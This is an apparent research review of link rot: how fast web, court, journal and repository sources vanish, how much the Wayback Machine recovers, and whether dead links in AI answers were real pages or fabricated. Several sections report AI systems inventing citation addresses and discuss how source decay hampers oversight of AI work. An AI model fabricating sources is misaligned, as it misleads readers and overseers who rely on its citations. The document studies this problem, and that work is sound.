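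The sample is too small to give precise rates. Sixteen theses from the arts faculty supplied 668 of the 990 links, so the citing habits of a few students could have shifted the totals. The librarians recorded what had happened to each page but did not check whether it still supported the student's sentence. A page with a minor redesign almost certainly still does, but a continually updated news page might not.

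### Repositories, code and data

Universities and research institutes run repositories, online collections where scholars deposit papers, theses and data for long-term access, so an author who cites an item in one has reason to expect it to last. Macgregor and Davidson tested 3,751 European repositories in June 2025 and classed 824 of them, or 22%, as dead. For 751 of those, the site name no longer existed.

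Some of the content survives elsewhere. Macgregor and Davidson describe "zombie" repositories that an institution has moved to a new address, often with new software, without redirecting the old links. A reader who follows a citation sees the same error screen but may find the document by searching for its title.

Macgregor and Davidson then searched CORE, a very large collection of open-access research, for references to the dead repositories. About 12,000 works pointed to roughly 19,000 addresses that no longer worked. The true number is probably higher, because CORE doesn't have the full text of every work. Some recent publications cited repositories that had already died, which Macgregor and Davidson call "dead on arrival" referencing. The problem is not new; Klein and colleagues mention an earlier study of newly published medical articles in which some links had failed within two days.

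An older worldwide check found a similar failure rate. Mannocci, Baglioni and Manghi (2022), in *Knock knock! Who's there?*, requested 13,356 repository addresses listed in four official registries, and about a quarter failed. They opened a random sample of the apparent successes by hand and found some pages unrelated to the repository. Sixteen Norwegian addresses redirected to one page, which had a notice that the link was not valid but no indication of where the repository had gone. These counts cover only homepages, so they don't measure how many documents have disappeared from repositories that still work.

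A source that fails a single test may also be only temporarily unavailable. Mannocci and colleagues found 36 of 146 Ukrainian repositories unreachable in June 2022, during the Russian invasion, including several in Kharkiv.

Links to code and data matter because they let readers rerun an analysis, not just read about it. Studies of these links have to separate sources that vanished from the many that authors never shared. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) describes a survey of 2,032 software engineering papers, most of which linked to no code repository. For *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), human readers checked 500 articles and found only 39 references to code.

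The links that authors do provide often fail. *Position* (2026), a study of machine learning papers, found public code for around half of them. It reports that when its program could not download code that a paper had linked to, the main reason was an unreachable address. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) covers 104 papers on using language models to confirm security flaws in software. In August 2026, the main code or data package was publicly reachable for 59 of them (57%). The other 43% includes papers for which the researchers found no package, so it is not a rate of link rot.

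Peer review can also lead to broken links. Many journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so authors upload their code to a service that gives it a temporary anonymous address. If they forget to replace that address before publication, the link in the finished paper expires. Two packages in the security study opened when the researchers first checked them but had expired by the time they tried to download them.

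## How fast do web sources vanish, and how much do archives recover?

About a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were gone by late 2023. Among pages from 2013, the share was 38%. The Wayback Machine has copies of roughly half of the missing pages. These figures come from samples of the open web, where AI systems find most of what they cite, whereas the studies of courts and journals cover sources that professionals picked. The broad studies found that between 25% and 65% of links were dead, but none of them sampled links from AI answers.

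### Three measurements

The 38% figure comes from *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The researchers took about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web. They requested the pages in October and November 2023, and 25% of the requests failed. For 16% of the pages, the site still worked but the page was gone, and for the other 9% the whole site had disappeared.

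Pew counted a page as dead only if its site name no longer existed or the server returned one of nine error codes. It counted soft 404s, 403s and most timeouts as working pages. The rule probably understates the loss overall, although a few of the nine codes, such as 503 (service unavailable), can be temporary.

Jonathan Zittrain, who had worked on the Supreme Court study, later led a study of links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton, 2021) covers only deep links, which lead to a specific page rather than a site's homepage. A quarter were dead, including 6% of those from 2018, 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998.

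Reviewers then compared the pages behind 4,500 of the working links with the articles that cited them, and judged that 13% no longer led to the information the reporter had meant. The share ranged from 4% for 2019 articles to 25% for 2009 articles. Almost all of these pages had simply been updated. A 2008 article, for example, linked to the page of a New York City Council member, and that address now leads to the page of whoever holds the seat. If the 2008 and 2009 results are combined, about 57% of the links from that time still opened and three-quarters of those still had the right material, so only about 43% would have been useful to a reader.

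The largest of the three studies is *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024), by Old Dominion University researchers working with the Internet Archive. It drew 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, all first archived between 1996 and 2021. By 2023, 64.7% were dead.

The Wayback Machine had no successful snapshot for 11% of these addresses, so some may never have led to a real page. Even if all of that 11% were counted as dead, excluding them would lower the figure only to about 60%.

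### Why the figures differ so much

The Old Dominion sample includes older addresses than Pew's, but age explains only part of the gap. Even among its addresses first archived between 2012 and 2021, 60% were dead in 2023, compared with an average loss of about 30% for Pew's pages from 2013 to 2021.

The choice of sites probably matters more. For *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) cut back the addresses from a few popular sites, such as Yahoo and Twitter, that would otherwise have dominated the sample. The final sample covers seven million sites, with an average of only about four addresses each, so small sites count for a lot. More than a third of the site names no longer existed in 2023. These accounted for 22% of all the addresses, compared with 9% in Pew's sample. Garg and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect an unbiased sample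 of the web.

The studies also define a dead page differently. The Old Dominion and New York Times teams counted a page that returned a 403 error as dead, and Pew did not.

Pew's results vary just as much with what it sampled. It found that 5% of external links on news pages were dead, compared with 25% in the New York Times study. But Pew took its news pages from a single crawl in spring 2023, so many of the links were probably recent, while the Times links went back to 1996. Pew also found that 11% of Wikipedia's reference links were dead, a figure that would likely be higher without bots that replace broken links with archived copies.

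Pew's general sample is the closest of these to the links an AI system cites when it searches the web, because all of its pages were online when Common Crawl collected them. But these are ordinary pages, and a search engine may favour better-maintained ones.

### What happens to a report with 40 links?

If 38% of pages vanish in ten years, 62% survive. Assuming a constant rate of loss, the share that survives each year is the tenth root of 0.62, or about 0.953, so about 4.7% of the remaining pages vanish every year.

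Suppose a deep research agent writes a report with 40 working links. After two years, each link has a 0.953² chance of still opening, or about 91%. The report should lose three or four links (40 × 0.09), and the chance that all 40 still open is 0.91⁴⁰, or about 2%.

The 2% depends on the links failing independently, but a redesign can break every link to a site at once. A report that relies heavily on one site is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests to keep all its links, and also more likely to lose many of them together, though the average loss stays the same.

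A constant rate also seems to underestimate losses among young links. Here are Pew's results for selected years, next to the losses that a steady 4.7% a year would produce.

| Year of crawl | Approximate time until Pew's check | Pages gone | Expected at 4.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 8% | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 7% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 11% |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 19% |
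| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 27% |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 39% |

Going by the rows for 2022 and 2021, the report would lose six to nine of its 40 links in two years, and the chance of keeping them all would be below 0.2%.

Each row covers a different set of pages, which is how the pages from 2017 could do better than those from 2019. But an early study by Wallace Koehler followed a single random collection of pages and found the same pattern. About 67% disappeared over four years, after which the rest held steady, according to *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009). A likely reason is that short-lived pages, such as event notices and job listings, disappear first, leaving pages that somebody maintains.

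Among dead addresses in the Old Dominion data with enough snapshots to estimate a lifespan, the median lifespan was 2.3 years, and more than 60% had failed within five years of their first snapshot. The median does not represent the typical life of a web page, because it excludes every page that was still alive.

The team's one-year half-life for deep links has the same problem, because it also uses only dead pages. About 40% of the deep links first archived between 2012 and 2021 survived to 2023, but only about 5% would have if half of all deep links vanished every year. Garg and colleagues also report shorter lifespans for newer homepages, but their method would produce that result even if lifespans hadn't changed, because a page first archived in 2018 and dead by 2023 can't have lasted more than five years.

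Zittrain and colleagues describe the rise in dead New York Times links with age as roughly linear, with no early plunge. The 6% loss for 2018 is close to what a constant rate would give. A report with 40 links to the kind of sources a newspaper links to might therefore lose three or four in two years, while one that cites a random mix of pages might lose twice as many.

Some forecasts for research links are close to the slower rate. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) estimates that papers on arXiv contain four to six million links to data and software, and that about a fifth of them will stop working within three to five years. The forecast uses a loss rate from earlier research, so it is not new evidence of how fast links fail.

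### How much does the Wayback Machine recover?

A dead link matters much less if someone saved the page. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports the results of checking Pew's addresses against the Archive's own collection. The 5.4 million addresses included links Pew had taken from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia.

| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
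|---|---|---|
| Page still alive | 56% | 18% |
| Page dead | 16% | 10% |

Of all the addresses, 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of those, so only 10% were lost. The post's opening summary wrongly says that the Wayback Machine has rescued about 15% of the dead pages, when the 15% is a share of all the pages.

The 18% that are alive but unarchived will be lost if their owners take them down before anyone copies them. The Internet Archive's reasons for the gap include limited resources, paywalls, pages that depend heavily on scripts, and sites that block its crawlers.

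Recovery is worse for older pages. In the general sample, the archive had copies of about half of all dead pages but only 38% of those from 2013. About 24% of all pages from that year were therefore both dead and missing from the archive.

The archive had nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample, but this is a poor measure of its normal coverage. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, and the archive had recently begun adding Common Crawl's collections to its own. Alam and Graham (2025), in *Lost, but Preserved*, the paper behind the post, call this "data contamination". Readers can still open those copies, but a recent page that Common Crawl missed is less likely to be in the archive, and nobody knows how much less likely.

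Both researchers work for the Internet Archive, which benefits from a high recovery rate, but they point out most of the weaknesses themselves. They searched only the Wayback Machine, so smaller archives may have some of the lost pages.

Alam and Graham's figure of 26% for dead pages is harder to explain. Pew found that 5 to 11% of the links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia were dead, and those links make up most of the 5.4 million. Alam and Graham count any error code as dead, including refusals that Pew treated as working pages, so some of their "dead" pages may open in a browser. They also count each address once, whereas Pew counted a popular working link every time it appeared. Both choices would raise their figure.

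A more serious limitation for someone checking a citation is that Alam and Graham count a page as rescued if its address is in the archive. They did not look for soft 404s or check what the snapshots contained. For example, they claim the Wayback Machine has rescued every dead address in the Old Dominion sample, even though 11% of the addresses in that sample had no successful snapshot. They also did not examine content drift, so a snapshot counts as a rescue even if it dates from years before the citation.

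For the report with 40 links, an archive search might recover about half of the dead ones, though the archived text may differ from what the AI system read. Anyone who treats a missing snapshot as a sign of fabrication would think the other half were made up.

### Pages removed on purpose

The highly visible removal of US federal pages in early 2025 affected a small share of what the government had online. FlowingData's *About 8,000 U.S. government pages taken down* (2025) reports that Ethan Singer of The New York Times compiled lists of more than seven million pages from the sitemaps of over 150 government sites, then repeated the process over the next day or so. About 8,000 pages, or 0.1%, had gone, including about 3,000 each from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Census Bureau. If federal pages normally vanish at Pew's average of 4.7% a year, about 330,000 of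 those seven million would disappear annually.

A sitemap count can't show whether a page moved or disappeared unless someone follows the redirects, as Singer did, and it provides no comparison with earlier presidencies. The Web Science and Digital Libraries group's *Establishing a Baseline by Administration for the Takedown of US Government Webpages* (2025) uses the Wayback Machine to make that comparison for one health agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. In the first month of Donald Trump's second term, 365 of 559,091 archived items went dead (0.065%). The rate was 0.108% at the start of Trump's first term, 0.015% under Joe Biden and zero under Barack Obama. The group says the Trump rates are 6 to 10 times higher than the others, but by its own counts they are about four and seven times the Biden rate.

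Deliberate removal damages citations more than these percentages suggest because it is concentrated in particular subjects. Bowman (2025), in *Humming along in an old church, the Internet Archive is more relevant*, reports that the missing material included pages on climate change, reproductive health and gender identity. A report on one of those topics could lose many of its sources in a weekend, even if a report on farm prices lost none.

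Officials also restored many pages with different wording. The CDC took down a Q&A page about its hospital safety network on February 1 and had restored it by February 14, with "gender" changed to "sex".

Archives were better prepared for this than for most losses. Libraries and research groups copy federal sites around every presidential election, and the 2024/2025 effort had saved more than 100 million pages by February 2025, according to Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025). Even so, the Wayback Machine seems to have missed a report on bird flu risks to people and pets that the CDC posted only briefly.

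In February 2026, the CIA closed The World Factbook, a reference work on the world's countries that had been online since the 1990s. The agency also removed the earlier editions and redirected every page to its closure notice (Willison, 2026, *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell*). Snapshots survive in the Wayback Machine, according to a Heise Online report quoted in Price (2026), *CIA Ends Publication of Its Popular World Factbook Reference Tool*. The old links would still count as alive under Pew's rule, because the closure notice loads normally, and under the rule in the New York Times study, which treats a redirect as a failure only if it leads to a homepage.

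### Which sources last longest?

Among the dead addresses in the Old Dominion study, homepages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and deep links 1.3 years. This advantage may be limited to older sites, because about 40% of each type first archived since 2012 were still alive. A homepage also rarely helps much in checking a specific claim.

Deep links to .gov and .edu sites failed more often than average in the New York Times study. Zittrain and colleagues attribute this to turnover among the people who run such sites, as happens at the White House.

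Simple, fixed pages tend to last longer than pages that a server assembles on request. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* examined 4,387 addresses cited in an online magazine about digital libraries and found that personal homepages and pages with dynamic content were more likely to disappear. Half of the magazine's links would fail in about ten years, compared with four years in an earlier study of two computing magazines. The magazine's contributors and readers worked on preserving digital material, which may have influenced what they cited.

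Social media posts are among the least durable sources. Pew followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 and found that 18% were no longer public by mid-June, at most about three months after posting. Half of the tweets that vanished did so within six days. About 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later reappeared, perhaps because the owner had temporarily made the account private or Twitter had lifted a suspension.

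## When an AI's citation does not open, was the source lost or never real?

Whether a dead link in an AI answer once led to a real page depends mostly on which system wrote it. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten AI systems and found that 5% to 18% did not open. Lost pages could explain nearly every failure for OpenAI's deep research agent and two versions of Claude. They probably explain a little under half of the failures for Google's agent, and apparently none for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All ten systems are now old, and these estimates depend on how much of the web the Wayback Machine has saved.

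### Ten systems and one archive

DRBench is a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Another team had already collected answers to them from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analysed the answers from ten of these, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report 53,090 links in the collection, but the ten systems account for only 23,269, so the larger number presumably includes the systems they left out. They dropped three of the omitted systems as anomalous because every link from them was labelled fabricated.

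A program requested each address while presenting itself as an ordinary browser. It counted a link as dead if the server returned an error code other than 403 or if the connection failed. It then labelled a dead link stale if the Wayback Machine had a snapshot of it from any date, and fabricated if there was no snapshot.

| System | Links | Dead | Stale | Labelled fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
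| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
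| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

At these rates, an average report from OpenAI's agent, with 41 links, would have about four dead links, one or two of them without a snapshot. An average report from Google's agent, with 113 links, would have about 21 dead links, 15 of them without a snapshot.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate links more often than chatbots with search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But almost three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, so the agents' pooled rate mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent fabricated links at a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots.

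Rao and colleagues read stale links as a sign that a system really searched the web, using an index that was partly out of date. It is reasonable to infer a real search, because a model that invents an address will rarely match one that an archive has saved. The evidence for an outdated index is weaker. DRBench appeared in 2025 and Rao and colleagues published their results in April 2026, so the links had time to die after the systems cited them. Pew found 8% of pages gone after about six months. All of the stale links from OpenAI's agent could have opened on the day it wrote the report.

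The four smaller OpenAI systems cited 109 dead links in total, and the Wayback Machine had no snapshot of any of them. Rao and colleagues infer that these models made up every dead address they cited.

That may be right, but a count of zero stale links is suspicious. Most of the links from these four systems worked, so the systems were citing many real pages, and some real pages go offline over time. Even at 0.8%, the lowest stale rate among the other systems, these four systems' 1,421 links should have included about 11 stale ones.

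One possible explanation is that the addresses in the answers don't match those in the archive. Some services add a tag to a link to track where visitors came from, and a lookup for the tagged address can miss a snapshot saved without the tag. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of citations from ten newer models, removed such tags before fetching the pages. Rao and colleagues extracted the DRBench links by matching text patterns and mention no such step. If their lookups failed for this reason, some of the 109 links were stale. Searching for the same addresses without the tags could settle this.

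### How many pages were real but never archived?

The archive is incomplete, so this test must mislabel some real pages as fabricated. Among Pew's addresses, the Wayback Machine had no copy of about 38% of the dead pages.

If the same ratio holds for pages that AI systems cite, the test should wrongly label 10 real pages as fabricated for every 16 stale links it finds. The test found that 6.6% of the links from OpenAI's agent were stale, so the expected share of real pages wrongly labelled fabricated is 4.1% of all its links (6.6% × 10/16). That is more than the 3.5% that the test labelled fabricated in total.

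| System | Labelled fabricated | Expected real but unarchived | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 and the three similar models | 5.4–8.8% | 0% | 5.4–8.8% |

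Rao and colleagues did not make this correction, which is only a rough estimate because its ratio comes from a different set of pages. By this estimate, unarchived pages could account for all the citations classed as fabricated for OpenAI's agent and the two Claude models, a quarter of those for Google's agent, and none for GPT-4.1.

The ratio may well be too pessimistic for cited pages. Search engines favour pages that many others link to, and an archive's crawler also finds pages by following links, so a page that an AI system cites has a better than average chance of being in the archive. If the Wayback Machine had archived 80% of the dead pages these systems cited, unarchived pages would explain about half of the fabricated share for OpenAI's agent, two-fifths for the Claude models and a tenth for Google's agent.

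The archive's coverage may also be worse than average for some pages. Some DRBench questions were in Chinese, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven. But poor coverage alone can hardly explain why so few of the dead links from Google's agent were archived. If all of those links had once been real pages, the archive would have held only 28% of them, less than half its rate for Pew's addresses.

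A dead link with no snapshot supports different conclusions depending on which system produced it. If it came from Google's agent, the estimated chance that it was fabricated is about three in four. The same evidence is of very little use in judging whether a link from OpenAI's agent was fabricated.

### Links that expire by design

Some links from Google's systems stop working on a schedule, even though the source stays online. Google Cloud's developer guide *Generate grounded answers with RAG* explains that when an application uses Google Search to support an answer, each source comes with an address that redirects to the publisher's page and remains accessible for up to 30 days. A sample response from Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, includes one of these addresses. The source's title names Al Jazeera, but the link begins with the name of a Google server.

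Readers also see these links in finished answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected about 143,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between June and September 2026. Gemini's redirects made up 1.8% of the 396,188 citations, or just under 3% of Gemini's own citations. Some had already expired, so the researchers could identify the website, which Gemini gives in the link's title, but not the page.

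An expired redirect fits neither of Rao and colleagues' categories. The source is real and may be unchanged, but the reader no longer has its address. The Wayback Machine is unlikely to have archived a temporary Google address, so the researchers' test would probably label the link fabricated.

This could affect the figure for Google's agent, because the DRBench answers were probably more than 30 days old when Rao and colleagues tested them. Rao and colleagues do not say whether any of the links were redirects. Most can't have been, since over 80% of the agent's links still worked, but if a tenth of its links were expired redirects, they would account for everything left after the archive correction. Seo and colleagues avoided the problem by following Gemini's redirects to the publisher's address when they collected the pages.

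### Are the fabrication rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds. They accept that real pages missing from the archive raise the rates, but they argue that other errors lower them by more. Gaps in the archive can make a stale link look fabricated, because they remove the evidence that a real page existed. Rao and colleagues write at one point that gaps can make a fabricated link look stale, but that mistake requires the archive to have a snapshot of the link's address, for example because a crawler saved an error page there.

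Their main support is an audit of links that their program could not classify. In a second benchmark, ExpertQA, 5,898 of 29,384 distinct links returned neither a success code nor a 404. The researchers sampled 600 of these and opened them in an automated browser that ran the pages' scripts. About 32% showed real content, 57% showed a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead. Of the sampled links that had originally returned a 403, only 0.3% were dead.

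This supports the decision not to count a 403 as a dead link. But Rao and colleagues also describe 99.7% of the 403 links as live, when only 16% displayed the page and the other 84% led to a barrier. A publisher's bot check can appear at any address on its site, even one where no page ever existed, so a barrier shows that the site works but not whether the page exists.

The audit also found an error in the other direction, as 52% of the links that had failed to connect were on working sites. The main test counts every failed connection as dead, so it will have misclassified some live pages. These pages make up about 1% of all addresses in the audited set, which is enough to matter when the rates in question are 3 or 4%.

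A better argument that the test undercounts fabricated links comes from Zhang, who found that about 13% of sites answer a nonsense address with a success code. Rao and colleagues' test would count a fabricated link to such a site as working. If fabricated links are spread evenly across sites, the true number would be about 15% higher than the test finds. That would raise the rate for OpenAI's agent from 3.5% to about 4.0%, but the rate could also fall to zero if the links counted as fabricated pointed to real pages that were never archived. So its rate isn't a lower bound, and neither are the rates for the Claude models. Whether the rate for Google's agent is a lower bound depends on how many of its links were expired redirects.

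### Dead links in search results

Rao and colleagues ran three newer models themselves on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, and collected 168,021 links. Overall, 8.2% of the links were dead. The rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers treat these links as citations, but they took them from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. Claude's records list search results, and GPT-5.1's list the sources consulted during the search. Many of these links may never have appeared in an answer. A language model can't invent an address in a list that a search engine gave it, so almost all the dead links in this set should point to real pages that had vanished, moved or blocked the program.

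ExpertQA therefore suggests that an AI system could copy every address correctly from its search results and still have 4 to 9% dead links. Seven of the ten DRBench systems had dead-link rates between 5.4% and 8.7%, and only Google's agent was far above that range. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, but it fits the estimate that many of the links labelled fabricated were real.

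The dead-link rate also varied by field. Theology had the highest rate at 11.4%, followed by classical studies at 11.1% and healthcare and medicine at 10.8%. Business had the lowest at 5.4%, just below architecture at 5.5%. The theology figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% to 14.6%.

Healthcare ranks so high mainly because of Claude, whose rate there was 17.4%, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. In healthcare, GPT-5.1's rate was 7.1% and Gemini's was 5.3%. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as clinical guidelines change. That would affect all three models, so it doesn't explain why Claude's rate was more than three times Gemini's. The models' search tools may have used different indexes or favoured different sites.

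GPT-5.1's dead-link rate was 8.5%, but that figure depends on how Reddit links, 18.2% of its total, are counted. Reddit refused many of the program's requests, but the pages opened in manual spot checks, so the researchers counted all 15,273 Reddit links as working. Leaving Reddit out would raise the rate to 10.4%, and counting every Reddit link as dead would raise it to 26.7%.

### When does a missing record prove fabrication?

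In some fields, such as law, failing to find a source is close to proof that it never existed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and the court sanctioned the lawyer. Such inventions are easy to expose because a citation to a published decision gives a volume and page number in a court reporter, a series that prints decisions in order, and legal databases index these series completely. If a different case appears on the cited page, the citation is wrong. If no database lists a case with the cited name either, the case was almost certainly invented.

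Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so a missing snapshot can't expose an invented link in the same way.

Even in law, a check is only as reliable as the index it uses. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested whether AI models could spot invented legal citations by searching CourtListener, the free database that the Harvard team used for its Supreme Court study. The searches missed some genuine citations, many of which used identifiers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these citations as invented, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Opus 4.8, flagged 11%. All three faced the same gaps in the index, so much of the difference comes from how readily each system treated "not found" as "not real". GPT-5 sometimes confirmed a citation by finding another opinion that cited the same case.

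Records of scholarly work are less complete than court reporters but more complete than records of the open web. Most journal articles have a registered DOI, and large databases list their titles and authors. Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing from these records.

### How 17% became 0.14%

A faulty detector can make fabricated citations seem far more common than they are. In January 2026, the first version of *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), an audit of scholarly references, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that led to no identifiable work. A revised version, dated November 2026, withdraws that figure and puts the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%.

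The first version extracted citations from PDF files. If a citation had a DOI, the program tried to open it. Otherwise it searched two databases for the title and scored the best match by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title)

For example, two 60-character titles that differ by nine edits score 85. The program classified citations scoring 85 or more as matches and those scoring below 50 as phantoms. By this method, 939 of 5,514 citations were phantoms.

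The first version already gave reason to doubt its headline figure, because it classed 737 of the 939 as "syntax errors", meaning real papers whose text the PDF extraction had garbled. Only 48, or less than 1% of all the citations in the study, counted as "pure hallucinations". İlter nevertheless used the full 17% to project that half of all citations would become unverifiable after about four generations of surveys citing earlier surveys. İlter also argued that 17% was probably a lower bound, because some of the unclassified citations might be phantoms too.

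İlter re-examined the first version after a reader asked a question about it. For the revision, the program read the reference lists from the papers' original source files, which avoids the errors that come from PDFs. İlter judged the doubtful cases by hand. Of roughly 9,000 references, 13 were fabricated or probably fabricated.

None of the original 939 phantoms was among them. The revised audit automatically verified 652 of the 939 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions or broken lines. İlter reviewed 37 by hand and found none fabricated. The other 42 were web pages, software, datasets, real works with faulty details, or references that the program had failed to check.

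Many of the supposedly invented DOIs failed because the PDF had lost the space after the DOI, so the program joined the identifier to the words that followed and tried to open the result. Of the 154 DOIs that failed, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short.

The first version also missed all 13 fabricated references. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and three of those papers contained nine of the fabrications. It missed the other four because they closely resembled real work. Several combined a real method or line of research with authors, a title and a venue that didn't belong to it, and two had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. Such a reference can score between 50 and 85 against the real title and pass as a minor error.

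The revised figure also has weaknesses. İlter judged the cases alone, reached 280 of the 326 verdicts without an individual search, and left four references unresolved. The audit covers a single subfield over four and a half months. Still, even if it missed several cases, the rate would be far below 1%.

When fabrication is this rare, most of the references flagged by even a good detector will be genuine. At İlter's rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would raise about seven false alarms for every real fabrication. Fabricated links are probably more common than that in some AI systems' answers, but Rao and colleagues' test can make the same mistake, because a real source that fails the lookup looks the same as an invented one.

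Other counts from 2026 find that fabricated references in published papers are uncommon but increasing. Rao and colleagues summarise two of them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found hallucinated references in 295 of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, and the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,000 published papers and reported an 81% increase in 2025. These are shares of papers, so they can't be compared directly with İlter's share of references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) finds that nonexistent references are spread thinly over many papers, whereas İlter found them concentrated in a few. It also reports that fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing have more nonexistent references, with a correlation of 0.44. That is consistent with AI causing much of the increase,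 though it doesn't show the origin of any particular reference.

### Newer models

Later tests suggest that dead links have become less common, at least when a system writes its answer. Onweller and colleagues at PwC ran 14 models on 130 questions, some from the benchmark Rao and colleagues used. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, as did 97.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 94.1% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates were lower for two openly available models, OSS-120B (83.9%) and Llama 4 Maverick (80.8%).

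These rates are better than Rao and colleagues' even though Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as broken. Onweller and colleagues retried failed requests up to five times and used a tool that could load pages built by scripts, which may explain part of the improvement. They also ran the models in their own research agent, so the results may not match those of the companies' products. They did not separate stale links from fabricated ones.

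They also varied the search limit for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2 to 150 tool calls. More than 92% of links worked at every limit. This is evidence against Rao and colleagues' suggestion that errors build up over many rounds of searching until an agent invents addresses, at least for these two models.

Seo and colleagues' low retrieval rate does not contradict this, because a person with a browser could probably have opened many of the pages their program missed. The program retrieved usable text from only 58.3% of 396,670 different addresses cited by ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often. The most common causes of failure were bot blocking, pages that depend on scripts, and files such as PDFs that the program did not handle, so the other 41.7% is not a rate of dead links, let alone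 of fabricated ones.

Newer models may still invent addresses when they write from memory. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to name ten addresses for each of 5,000 searches in which the user wanted a particular site, without using the web. Depending on the model, 38 to 61% of the addresses appeared in a pool of 349 million that people had clicked on. Some of the rest may be real, because the pool leaves out pages that nobody in the data clicked. The models also had to give ten addresses for every search, so they had to guess once they ran out of addresses they knew. Even so, the result suggests that it is risky to trust an exact address that a model wrote without searching.

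How often readers see such links depends on how readily a system searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models through the companies' developer services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them and GPT-5.3 for only 140. Any link in GPT-5.3's other 860 answers would have to come from the user's prompt or the model's memory.

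## How does source decay weaken human oversight of AI?

Source decay does the most harm when someone checks an AI system's work long after it was written and can compare it only with the live page. It has almost no effect on a rater who reads a saved passage, and little on a reader who clicks a link the day the work is written. An auditor who checks two years later may be unable to tell an honest system from a dishonest one, because many of the links from both are dead.

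### What can go wrong between citing and checking?

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a source P as supporting a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They attach a time to the statement because its meaning can depend on when someone makes it. Their example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", was true in 2021 but would have been false in 2010.

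The definition does not specify which version of the source counts. P can be a pointer to a paragraph on the web, which leads to whatever text is there when someone follows it. The system cited its source properly if the text it read supports the statement, but a checker who has only the link can test the statement only against the current text.

| Text the system read | Text the checker finds | Likely result |
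|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | None, because the page is gone | The checker can't confirm a sound claim |
| Does not support the claim | None, because the page is gone | The error stays hidden |
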